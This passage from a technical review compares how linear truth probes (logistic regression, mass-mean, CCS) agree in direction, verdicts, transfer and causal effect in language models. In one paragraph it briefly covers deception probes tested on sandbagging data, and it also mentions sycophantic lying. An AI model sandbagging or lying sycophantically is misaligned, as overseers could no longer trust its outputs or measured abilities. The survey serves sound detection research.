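This explanation makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the truth labels. If a reference probe has learned the test dataset's labels almost perfectly, its scores closely match those labels, so similarity to it is close to a measure of accuracy. The result is good evidence that the weighting by C is right, but it doesn't provide a way to predict transfer to unlabelled data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that the method needs labelled examples from the target, and anyone who has those can compute the AUROC directly.

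The relation held in all eight conditions, which covered three models, several layers, and tasks other than truth. Its R² was above 0.93 in every condition, while the plain cosine's ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. The relation's R² fell to 0.79 with a mass-mean probe as the reference, and to 0.83 with the within-class covariance. Dropping the covariances between coordinates reduced it to 0.44 on the truth datasets, so rescaling each coordinate separately is no substitute for using the full covariance matrix.

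### Comparing subspaces

Principal angles extend the ordinary angle between two directions to planes and larger subspaces. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) defines them step by step. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors at right angles to those already used, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. To compute the angles, one puts perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of matrices U and V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles. *Data-Adaptive Grassmann Manifold Representations for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment* (2026) combines the angles into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squared sines.

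For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Each vector in one pair is at 45 or 135 degrees to both vectors in the other, but both principal angles between the spans are zero. The plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees with that plane, because the two planes share a line and are perpendicular to each other.

*Subspace Chronicles* (2023) used principal angles to compare probes for different linguistic tasks, and for the same task at different points in a language model's training. For truth, principal angles are useful where individual directions differ but the plane they span may be stable, as with affirmative and negated statements. The chance level rises with the dimension of the subspaces. For example, the closest directions in two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a cosine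 of about 0.22. Like the plain cosine, principal angles weight all coordinates equally unless one first multiplies both sets of vectors by the square root of C.

### Transfer and intervention

Transfer accuracy, the accuracy of a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. If all the scores on the new dataset shift upwards, accuracy can drop to 50% even though every true statement still scores above every false one. Such shifts don't change AUROC, which also distinguishes a useless direction (0.5) from a reversed one (0).

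Two datasets can share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a dataset about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the probe's AUROC was only 0.61. They then restricted the training activations to about 14 of their top 100 principal components and refitted the probe on the same role-playing examples. The AUROC rose to 0.83, close to the 0.87 of a probe trained on the sandbagging data. This shows that a direction that worked for both datasets existed, although ordinary training didn't find it. They chose the components using labelled sandbagging examples, so the method isn't a practical way to find such a direction.

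In an intervention, researchers shift the model's activations along a direction to test whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark measure the result with the normalized indirect effect (NIE), the share of the gap between the model's verdicts on true and false statements that the shift closes. Suppose the model's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false" averages −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.0. If the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.3, the NIE is 0.7.

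In the example with redundant coordinates, later layers might read only the first number. Shifting the second would then have no effect, even though a probe on it is 99.96% accurate. Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B. When they added a direction that predicted truth across all their domains to the activations, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell. Adding directions specific to one domain raised that preference on average. The effects were small, changing the odds by about 7% and 5% respectively.

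Each measure bears on one of the four senses of agreement:

| Measure | Sense of agreement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Direction | The two vectors |
| Mahalanobis cosine | Scores on one dataset, and so roughly verdicts | The vectors and unlabelled activations |
| Share of matching verdicts | Verdicts | The vectors, thresholds and unlabelled activations |
| Transfer AUROC | Verdicts, but only indirectly | Truth labels for the new dataset |
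| Principal angles | Subspace | Several directions from each method |
| NIE | Effect on the output | Running the model with altered activations |

Transfer AUROC measures agreement only indirectly, because two probes can score equally well and still disagree on individual statements. If two probes are each right on 90% of statements and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of statements. Only agreement above that level indicates that they share more errors than chance would produce.

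### When the measure changes the conclusion

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained LR probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Most cosines between the probes were below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal. But their main model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.5 is 30 times the typical size for random vectors. The plain cosine also predicted transfer only weakly, with an R² of 0.35, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the metric.

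A better metric would only partly reverse the conclusion, because many of the transfers did fail. Even probes trained on six of the datasets did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. These results support the claim that truth probes depend on the task, but only the cosines support the claim that the directions are orthogonal.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.25 among ten LR probes, each trained on a different 500 comments from one dataset, and concludes that the probes learned substantially different decision boundaries. The low cosine doesn't imply this. With so few examples, much of each vector may lie in directions that barely affect the scores, so the ten probes could still classify comments in nearly the same way.

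A cosine close to chance can be compatible with a single underlying concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank competing instructions, found an average absolute cosine of 0.022 between mass-mean and whitened mass-mean directions, though both separated the classes cleanly. Whitening alone can produce a cosine this low. If the within-class variance in the most variable direction is r times that in the least variable one, the cosine between the mass-mean direction Δ and the whitened direction Σ⁻¹Δ can be as low as 2√r/(1 + r), which is 0.02 for r = 10,000.

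The choice of measure also affects how stable a probe appears. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to recognise activations from step-by-step reasoning that lead a model to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between the weight vectors was 0.82 for a Llama model and 0.84 for a Qwen model, while between the patterns it was 0.99 for both. They conclude that the direction in which the activations differ is more stable than the weights. But any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their questions, and the cosine between patterns depends mostly on the few directions with the highest variance, so a value near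 1 is easier to reach than it seems.

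## Do logistic regression, mass-mean probes and CCS agree on the same statements?

The three methods tend to classify simple factual statements the same way, but researchers have rarely measured the angles between their directions. Most later work starts from Marks and Tegmark's comparison, which used three sizes of LLaMA-2. They trained logistic regression and mass-mean probes on a random 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other datasets. For CCS, they paired statements about cities with their negations, and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones.

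### Accuracy in LLaMA-2

In the 7B model, mass-mean probes were less accurate than logistic regression and CCS. In the 13B and 70B models, all three methods had similar average accuracy across the test sets.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons ("larger than" plus "smaller than"). In both larger models, these probes classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every method, so any two methods must have classified more than 90% of the translations the same way.

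### Effects on the model's output

Marks and Tegmark first tested which activations affect LLaMA-2's answer to a prompt that ends by asking whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" is true. They copied activations from this run, one at a time, into a run with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", and recorded how far each one moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Activations at the statement's last word and full stop had a strong effect in some layers, so they shifted these in the main experiment.

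The main experiment used prompts with two labelled Spanish translations followed by an unlabelled one. The probe's direction was added to the activations if the unlabelled translation was false and subtracted if it was true. None of the probes had been trained on translations. The table gives the normalized indirect effects (NIEs), where 1 is a full effect.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
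|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | LR | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | LR | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | LR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | LR | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
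| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | LR | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Among the probes trained on true and false statements, mass-mean has the highest NIE in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap is widest in the 13B model, where training on cities and their negations gives a false-to-true NIE of 0.85 for mass-mean, 0.33 for LR and 0.31 for CCS. In the 70B model, the corresponding figures are 0.81, 0.61 and 0.55, and all three methods score 0.95 or more in the true-to-false direction.

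So the three directions are not interchangeable, at least in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark conclude that mass-mean probes find directions that are more causally involved in the model's output. This reading of the table is reasonable but has two problems.

The first is that the methods shift activations by different amounts. Each direction is scaled so that adding it changes the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For a probe with unit vector w, this requires a shift of length w · Δ, which is the length of Δ times the cosine of the angle between w and Δ. The mass-mean probe shifts activations by Δ itself. An LR probe at 60 degrees to Δ shifts them half as far, and moves them only a quarter of the way along Δ. Shorter shifts may therefore explain some of the gap in NIE, but measuring how much would require a comparison at equal lengths.

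The other problem is that mass-mean has the same advantage when the training data have nothing to do with truth, so the advantage isn't good evidence that it locates truth better. The last pair of rows in the table shows this for the "likely" dataset, which is nonfactual text that ends in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable one. Probes trained on it do worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, yet in the 13B model its mass-mean direction has a false-to-true NIE of 0.70, against 0.05 for LR. The high correlation between truth and probability in the translations may explain why a "likely" direction has any effect on them, but not why only the mass-mean version does. Marks and Tegmark don't resolve this.

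Accuracy and NIE can also move in opposite directions. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training set made probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it lowered the mass-mean probe's NIE from 0.71 to 0.26.

The narrower gap in the 70B model is hard to attribute to size alone. In that model, the copying experiment found information about the whole statement in the hidden states at the final punctuation mark for cities but not for translations, so the same intervention may act on a different stage of the computation.

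### Later comparisons of accuracy

Later studies with newer models often find that LR performs slightly better. Ying and colleagues compared LR, mass-mean and whitened mass-mean probes on Llama-3.3-70B, with three ways of handling the tokens of each statement. LR on averaged tokens had the best AUROC across domains. But they had used LR to choose the five layers for the comparison, which gave it an advantage.

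LR also came out ahead of mass-mean in *How Context Shapes Truth*, on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. A small neural network did worse than LR, so a more flexible classifier brought no benefit. The training and test statements came from the same dataset, a setting that favours LR over plain mass-mean. (Bürger and colleagues also compared these methods, as part of their work on negation.)

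"LR" isn't a single direction either, because the result depends on the penalty on the length of w. Suppose the penalty is (λ/2)|w|² and λ is very large. Then w stays close to zero and every predicted probability stays close to ½. The loss pulls w along the average of (y − ½)h, where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. With equally many of each, this average is Δ/4. The penalty pulls back with strength λw, and the two balance at

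w = Δ/(4λ),

which is the mass-mean direction. As the penalty shrinks to zero on a training set that a plane can separate, the direction moves to the maximum-margin separator instead. Whether LR agrees with mass-mean therefore depends partly on a setting that researchers usually choose for accuracy.

The choice of penalty can change a study's conclusions. Ying and colleagues report that post-training moves sycophantic lying (agreeing with a user against the model's own earlier answer) further from other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, this effect appeared with a penalty of 1 but not with the 0.0001 they used in their main experiments.

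In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared LR with a mean difference on a related concept, the correctness of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation of the wrong answers from the activation of the right one, then averaged these differences. They trained an LR probe on the same 200 question-answer activations. Across five models and two benchmarks, the accuracies of the two methods differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

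Armstrong and colleagues go too far in concluding that the mean difference captures all the discriminative information in the 50 examples. By their own estimate, an improvement must reach about 8 points to be statistically significant, so their test could easily miss a real difference of a few points. Two methods with equal accuracy can also disagree on many questions. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, both methods were right about 61% of the time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. If they failed on entirely different questions, they would pick different answers 78% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, but we can't determine it from accuracy alone.

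### Angles between the directions

None of these comparisons includes the cosine between an LR truth probe and a mass-mean truth probe trained on the same statements, and such direct measurements are scarce. The closest are Venkatesh and Kurapath's cosines between "truthfulness" vectors, which represent a trait of generated text rather than the truth of individual statements.

The most detailed measurements come from a study of a different concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* is about conflicts between instructions, such as a developer's system prompt that asks for JSON and a user who asks for plain text. Its probes predict which instruction the model will follow. They have nothing to do with truth, but the methods are the same, and the study reports the average absolute cosine across layers for each pair of methods:

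| Methods | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean and whitened mass-mean | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Mass-mean and LR | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Whitened mass-mean and LR | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

In the Llama model, the mass-mean and whitened mass-mean directions are not much more similar than random vectors, whose similarity would average about 0.012. The similarity between the whitened mass-mean and LR directions is far above that level.

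LR and whitened mass-mean are the closest pair in all three models, which fits the theory that they should coincide under ideal conditions. But their cosine is only about 0.3, well below the 1 expected if they coincided. Limited data, the penalty on LR and unequal covariances could all contribute to the gap. The whitening could also contribute, because it used almost no regularisation and so gave a lot of weight to low-variance directions, where covariance estimates are least reliable.

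The table compares the directions of three probes that were not equally accurate. In the Llama model, the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.97 for whitened mass-mean, 0.92 for LR and 0.81 for mass-mean. The mass-mean probe did barely better than a classifier with no access to the activations, which reached 0.80 using only which instructions were in conflict, how the prompt worded them and which side gave each one. The three methods also peaked at different layers, while the cosines are averages over all layers, including those where the probes work less well.

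The study also tested on four of the conflicts whether directions could change the model's behaviour. Without intervention, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses. The whitened mass-mean direction separated the two outcomes best, but adding it raised the share only to 15.6%. Adding the average of four LR directions, one per conflict, raised it to 53.0%. The study did not test plain mass-mean, so this doesn't contradict the LLaMA-2 results. In both studies, accuracy predicted poorly which direction would change the output most.

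### How much the contrast pairs explain

CCS is trained without truth labels, so its agreement with the labelled methods seems surprising. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that CCS's accuracy comes more from the contrast pairs than from its loss. If he is right, simpler methods should do about as well on the same pairs, and their agreement with CCS should be less surprising.

The algebra supports him to a point. When every pair has one true and one false member, the mass-mean direction is exactly the average of the true-minus-false differences. An unsupervised method works with the same differences but doesn't know their signs. Call the average difference m, and suppose the individual differences scatter around it with variance σ₁² along m and σ₂², σ₃² and so on along the other axes, with no correlation between axes. The top component of the uncentred differences is then m whenever

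|m|² + σ₁² is larger than each of σ₂², σ₃², ...

When the statements in each pair differ in little besides truth, |m|² is large compared with the other variances. The labels then add almost nothing except the overall sign, and the methods agree because of how people built the pairs.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the choice of contrast affected accuracy far more than the method used to turn it into a direction. Besides subtracting the activations of wrong answers from those of right ones, they tried subtracting the activation of the question without an answer. On ARC-Challenge, this change lowered accuracy by 19 to 39 points in the three smaller models, whereas switching between LR and the mean difference changed it by at most 2.1 points. At one layer of the smallest Llama model, however, the two contrasts gave almost the same direction.

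In LLaMA-2, too, labelled probes generalised better after training on statements together with their opposites, so the benefit of opposites isn't unique to CCS. The NIE for CCS is within 0.06 of that for LR in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the 13B model it is usually much further from that for mass-mean. This would be expected if the two statements in a pair share most of their variation apart from truth, because CCS then approaches the whitened mass-mean direction, as LR does under ideal conditions. The NIEs are only weak evidence that CCS and LR find similar directions, since different directions can have the same NIE and CCS can return different directions on different runs.

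If the contrast pairs largely determine which direction each method finds, agreement between CCS and LR is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. The model must still represent the difference between the members of a pair, but the methods no longer provide independent evidence that this difference is truth. They could all be detecting another property that consistently separates the members.

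The loss still matters. Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes did much worse on the same cities pairs without the confidence term. The top principal component failed at the full stop, as happens when the variance along another direction exceeds |m|² + σ₁².

Cleaner pairs don't always help either. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) built pairs of programs that differ only in the fault that makes one of them incorrect. These pairs did not yield a better direction than pairs of independently written programs, which also differ in style and variable names, although Emmons's argument implies they should. On one benchmark, a direction from the controlled pairs separated such pairs with high accuracy but did not work for ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs.

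## Do repeated runs of one method find the same direction?

Repeated runs of CCS find similar directions on datasets that the model handles well, but on other datasets accuracy can vary between runs from chance to over 90%. Even where the runs find similar directions, many directions perpendicular to the one CCS finds classify statements almost as well.

### Where the randomness enters

CCS starts from a random vector and adjusts it to reduce a loss that has more than one low point. A direction that separates the pairs well has a loss near zero, and so does its exact opposite. The zero vector, halfway between them, gives every input a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. Because the loss rises between two low points, it isn't convex (bowl-shaped), so CCS isn't guaranteed to reach the same vector from every start.

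LR with a penalty on the squared length of w has a convex loss with a single minimum, so on a fixed training set the seed makes no difference if the optimiser converges. The mass-mean probe is calculated from a formula, with no random initialisation. For both methods, only the choice of training statements can change the direction, including through the random split into training and test sets.

For a mass-mean probe, the effect of the sample is easy to estimate. Let T be the within-class variance summed over all coordinates, and n the number of training statements in each class. The error in each class mean has an average squared length of T/n, so the error in Δ has one of 2T/n. If the variation is spread over many dimensions, the errors from two independent samples are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine between the two estimates is about

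|Δ|² / (|Δ|² + 2T/n).

If T is ten times |Δ|², the cosine is 0.50 with 20 statements per class, 0.83 with 100 and 0.97 with 600. Changing only the train/test split understates this variation, because two random 80% training sets from the same data share 80% of their statements on average.

### Ten seeds on two models

Roger (2023) reports the most detailed test of CCS's stability in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. He kept only the datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and ran every experiment with 10 seeds.

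One CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. CCS therefore doesn't just pick up an unrelated quirk of each dataset.

Roger then trained CCS on single datasets with different seeds and computed the cosines between the directions it found. He concludes that CCS always finds roughly the same direction, at least where its accuracy is high, as it was for UnifiedQA and for film reviews in GPT-J. He considers a cosine of 0.4 already quite large. That is about 13 times the typical size for random vectors in UnifiedQA, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, and about 26 times in GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096.

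A cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees, so "roughly the same direction" is a generous description. Some of that angle may come from the random starting vectors. Under plain gradient descent, every update to θ is a weighted sum of training activations, so any part of the starting vector that is perpendicular to all of them never changes. These unchanged parts lower the cosine between two runs without affecting their training scores. Roger's optimiser also shrinks the weights and rescales each coordinate, so this argument holds only approximately for his probes. The Mahalanobis cosine between seeds would be a better test.

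His probes often failed to meet the conditions that the CCS loss is meant to enforce. A probe that gives every input the same probability p has a loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which has a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. The trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test questions, because they gave the "Yes" and "No" versions both a probability near 1, or both near 0. Accuracy stayed high because the answer depends only on which version gets the higher probability. For example, with p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.90, the loss is 1.53 but the answer is still "Yes".

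Roger attributes the high test loss to overfitting, and removing the small penalty on the weights made it much worse. Burns replied that test loss isn't essential for an unsupervised method, because one can always add the new questions to the training data. That is a fair defence of CCS for sorting a given set of questions into two groups, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a fixed direction to apply to new statements.

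Roger also found that adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer but did not affect LR. The drop in CCS's accuracy was smaller eight layers earlier, and such additions made no difference in UnifiedQA.

### Untrained probes as a baseline

Roger also tested untrained probes, which used random directions. They averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, so 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. Their accuracy exceeds 50% partly because the evaluation flips the predictions of any probe that scores below 50%. But if a probe's predictions are unrelated to the correct answers, flipping raises its expected accuracy only to about 54% on 100 questions.

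The rest depends on how much of the difference between "Yes" and "No" inputs is due to truth. The verdict on a question depends only on the sign of w · (h⁺ − h⁻). Suppose these differences centre on m when "Yes" is correct and on −m when it isn't, with normally distributed noise spread over many dimensions. If r is |m|² divided by the total variance of the noise, a random direction with the better sign has an average accuracy of

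½ + arctan(√r)/π.

| Share of the variance in pair differences due to truth | Average accuracy of a random direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

By this estimate, an average of 75% means that truth accounts for about half of the variance in the pair differences. This is a very favourable setting for any probing method. Burns also took the result as evidence that truth is salient in these activations, though he doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. He pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. (The wording classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* provide a different baseline.)

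### Twenty perpendicular directions

To find out whether the CCS direction is unique, Roger used a procedure he calls recursive CCS, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose:

1. Train a CCS probe as usual.
2. Train another one whose direction must be perpendicular to that of the first.
3. Keep going, with each new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones.

Roger did this for 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA probes trained on all datasets, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% between the first and second rounds and was only slightly lower after 20. He concludes that the model has at least 20 truth-like directions and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to its beliefs. Combinations of these directions often work as well, so there are about a million candidates even if each direction is either included or left out.

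Burns agreed that CCS doesn't find a uniquely good direction, but questioned whether the 20 directions differ in any way that matters. If true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, many different planes fit between them and classify the answers almost identically. Similar accuracies don't show whether the 20 directions do this, because the first two probes, for example, could still disagree on up to 17% of questions.

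In two simple models, each of 20 coordinates equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, where y is 1 for true and −1 for false. Each coordinate alone classifies about 92% of the answers correctly. In the first model, the noise is the same in all 20 coordinates, so they classify every answer the same way and are effectively one detector. In the second, the noise is independent, so their errors differ and their average is almost always correct.

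Averaging the 20 probes would therefore help distinguish these cases. A reader suggested this, but Roger expected little improvement, since LR could already have found any useful linear combination. He left the experiment to others. Another reader replied that averaging often helps on test data because it cancels uncorrelated errors.

The same is true of methods that use labels. *Null It Out* (2020), which is about removing protected attributes from representations, reports that a new classifier can often still recover the attribute after one linear classifier's direction is removed. Its method therefore removes one direction after another, much as recursive CCS does.

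### Removing the mean difference

But when Roger removed the mass-mean direction instead, both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50% accuracy. He removed it by replacing each activation h with h − (h · δ)δ, where δ is the unit vector along Δ.

It seems odd that removing one direction can destroy the information when 20 perpendicular directions each carry it. The explanation is that the best direction for classifying statements is usually not the best one for erasing the difference between them. Take the earlier example of two long clouds with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.9:

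| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Best accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| LR, (1, −0.9) | 99% | 69% |
| Mass-mean, (1, 0) | 84% | 50% |

The LR direction is the better classifier, but removing it leaves a gap between the class means. Removing a direction whose cosine with Δ is c leaves a gap √(1 − c²) times as long as the original, or 98% of the original length when c = 0.2.

The directions from recursive CCS can't all be close to Δ. They are perpendicular to each other, so their squared cosines with Δ add up to at most 1. With 20 directions, the average squared cosine is at most 0.05, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.22. Most rounds therefore remove very little of the mean difference.

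### What the erasure theorem explains

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

If true and false statements have the same mean μ, a linear probe's average prediction is w · μ + b for both classes. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss of the average prediction, so the probe does no better than a constant guess of w · μ + b. Conversely, if the means differ, LR can improve on a constant guess, because when it starts from w = 0 with equally many true and false statements, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w is Δ/4, which is nonzero.

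The theorem means that removing Δ has to work on the data used to compute it, whatever the labels represent, even if they were assigned by coin flips. One reader of Roger's post illustrated this with artificial data in which two separate coordinates both predicted the label. Removing the mean difference still left no decent linear classifier. Roger's result would look the same if there were several truth-like features, so it doesn't support the idea that there is just one, as Burns had taken it to suggest.

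Roger's result does have some empirical content, because the theorem is about average loss, not accuracy. Suppose 90% of true statements score 1 and 10% score −9, while false statements have the opposite scores. Both classes have a mean score of zero, yet the sign of the score classifies 90% of the statements correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which introduced this method of removal, acknowledges that outliers can make it fail in theory, but finds that it works better in practice than removing one classifier after another. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which would be 0.81 in this example. The drop to 50% in Roger's experiments suggests that the activations don't have strong outliers of this kind. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the labels.

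### The dispute over redundancy

Roger argued that, because removing one direction was enough, the many CCS directions weren't due to "intrinsic redundancy" in the data. Alex Mennen objected in the comments with the example of a vector in which every coordinate equals the same quantity X plus a tiny amount of noise. Subtracting the coordinates' average from each coordinate removes all information about X, but the original data are highly redundant, since any single coordinate is enough to recover X almost perfectly.

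Roger acknowledged that his definition was narrow and distinguished two kinds of redundancy. Data have "correlation redundancy" if many perpendicular directions each predict the label, and "ablation redundancy" if the label is still predictable after any one direction is removed. He believed that real datasets have a lot of correlation redundancy but little ablation redundancy.

Mennen replied that ablation redundancy really measures nonlinearity. If a feature is a linear function v · h of the activation h, then removing the direction Cv, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, always erases the feature from linear probes. Any remaining direction w is perpendicular to Cv, so the covariance between its scores and the feature, wᵀCv, is zero. In Sadeghi and Becker's terms, v is the filter and Cv is the pattern. Removing the filter instead of the pattern can leave information behind.

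Mennen is right that the ablation result doesn't show whether the data are redundant. For true/false labels, Belrose and colleagues' theorem is more general than his argument, because removing Δ makes the class means equal even if truth isn't a linear function of the activations. Many perpendicular classifiers can therefore exist even when removing a single direction erases the difference between the means. But this doesn't settle Burns's question of whether those classifiers label the same statements as true.

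### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem later ran CCS from 30 random starts on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table shows some of their accuracies, in percent. EntailmentBank, SNLI and RTE are datasets about whether one statement follows from others.

| Dataset and token | Lowest | Median | Highest | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish translations, full stop | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
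| Cities, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews, answer | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 89 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 50 |

The seed hardly affects accuracy on simple factual statements. On EntailmentBank, most runs do well but at least one does no better than chance, so someone who ran CCS only once could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the answer. These figures are accuracies, not cosines, so even the stable rows don't prove that the 30 directions coincide.

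The last column shows a version of CCS without a random start. It picks the unit vector w that minimizes the sum of (w · h⁺)(w · h⁻) over all pairs, so the two members of a pair tend to have large scores of opposite sign. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data. The method's accuracy almost exactly matches that of CCS where CCS is stable, and elsewhere lies between the lowest and highest CCS results.

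Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets on which CCS is unreliable are those where no single eigenvalue stands out clearly. This suggests that these datasets contain several contrasts of similar strength and that the random start influences which one CCS finds.

Removing the random start means the result no longer depends on the seed, but on such data the direction can still depend heavily on the sample. Suppose the two strongest contrasts have strengths of 1 and 0.5, and a new sample adds an interaction of 0.01 between them. The top direction then turns by about 1 degree. If the strengths are 1 and 0.99, the same change turns it by 32 degrees.

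### Changes in wording and labels

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS gives consistent results when the wording changes. They applied it to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and safe statements instead of false and true ones. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the probability that the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both, assuming its two outputs are independent.

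In layers of the larger models that separated the statements reasonably well, the index differed by 0.073 on average between pairs built with "not" and pairs that also included rephrasings. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed it by 0.322. So the probes respond to the meaning of the negation, not just to an extra word. But the study averages 10 CCS runs, and its confidence intervals reflect variation across layers, so we can learn little from it about stability across seeds. For example, an average accuracy of 75% could come from ten runs at 75%, or from five at 100% and five at 50%.

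One can also retrain a labelled probe on the same statements with different labels. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using 21 models and statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. Some statements were about fictional places ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others about invented ones ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with some of the fictional or invented statements labelled as true.

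Retraining changed few verdicts. Among true statements that the original probe had accepted, the median share that the retrained probe rejected stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for word meanings. This effect is small given how many labels changed, since the largest relabelled group in the cities data has 1,752 statements, compared with 2,768 true ones.

However, the rejection rate counts only true statements that the probe stops accepting. It leaves out false statements that the retrained probe may start to accept, and this error is more likely because adding examples to the "true" class tends to make a probe accept more statements. The direction could also have moved a good deal without changing many of the verdicts that the study counts.

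The choice of probe can also affect such results. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scored individual statements for stability using several kinds of probe. The main finding, that the probability a probe assigns to a statement doesn't fully explain the statement's stability, held for all of them. Statements about cities were mostly very stable with a support vector machine, while those about drugs and word meanings varied more. This difference was much weaker with a mass-mean probe, and the statements about cities scored far lower in several models.

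## Does a direction learned from one kind of statement work on another?

A direction learned from one kind of simple factual statement often works on another, sometimes with hardly any loss of accuracy. It works less well on a model's own answers to questions, and barely at all on some kinds of lie. Training on many kinds of statement at once gives a direction that works on nearly all of them, but that direction could exist even if the model had no single feature for truth.

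### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained a mass-mean probe on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than"), and it correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, although the two topics have almost nothing in common. A probe trained on statements about cities did much worse on the negations of those statements, although that transfer seems easier. It classified 75% of the negations correctly in the 13B model and only 37% in the 70B model, which is worse than guessing.

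The wording classifiers from *How High Is 0.6?* indicate how much of this could be due to shared wording. Each classifier was trained on the same statements as the corresponding probe.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
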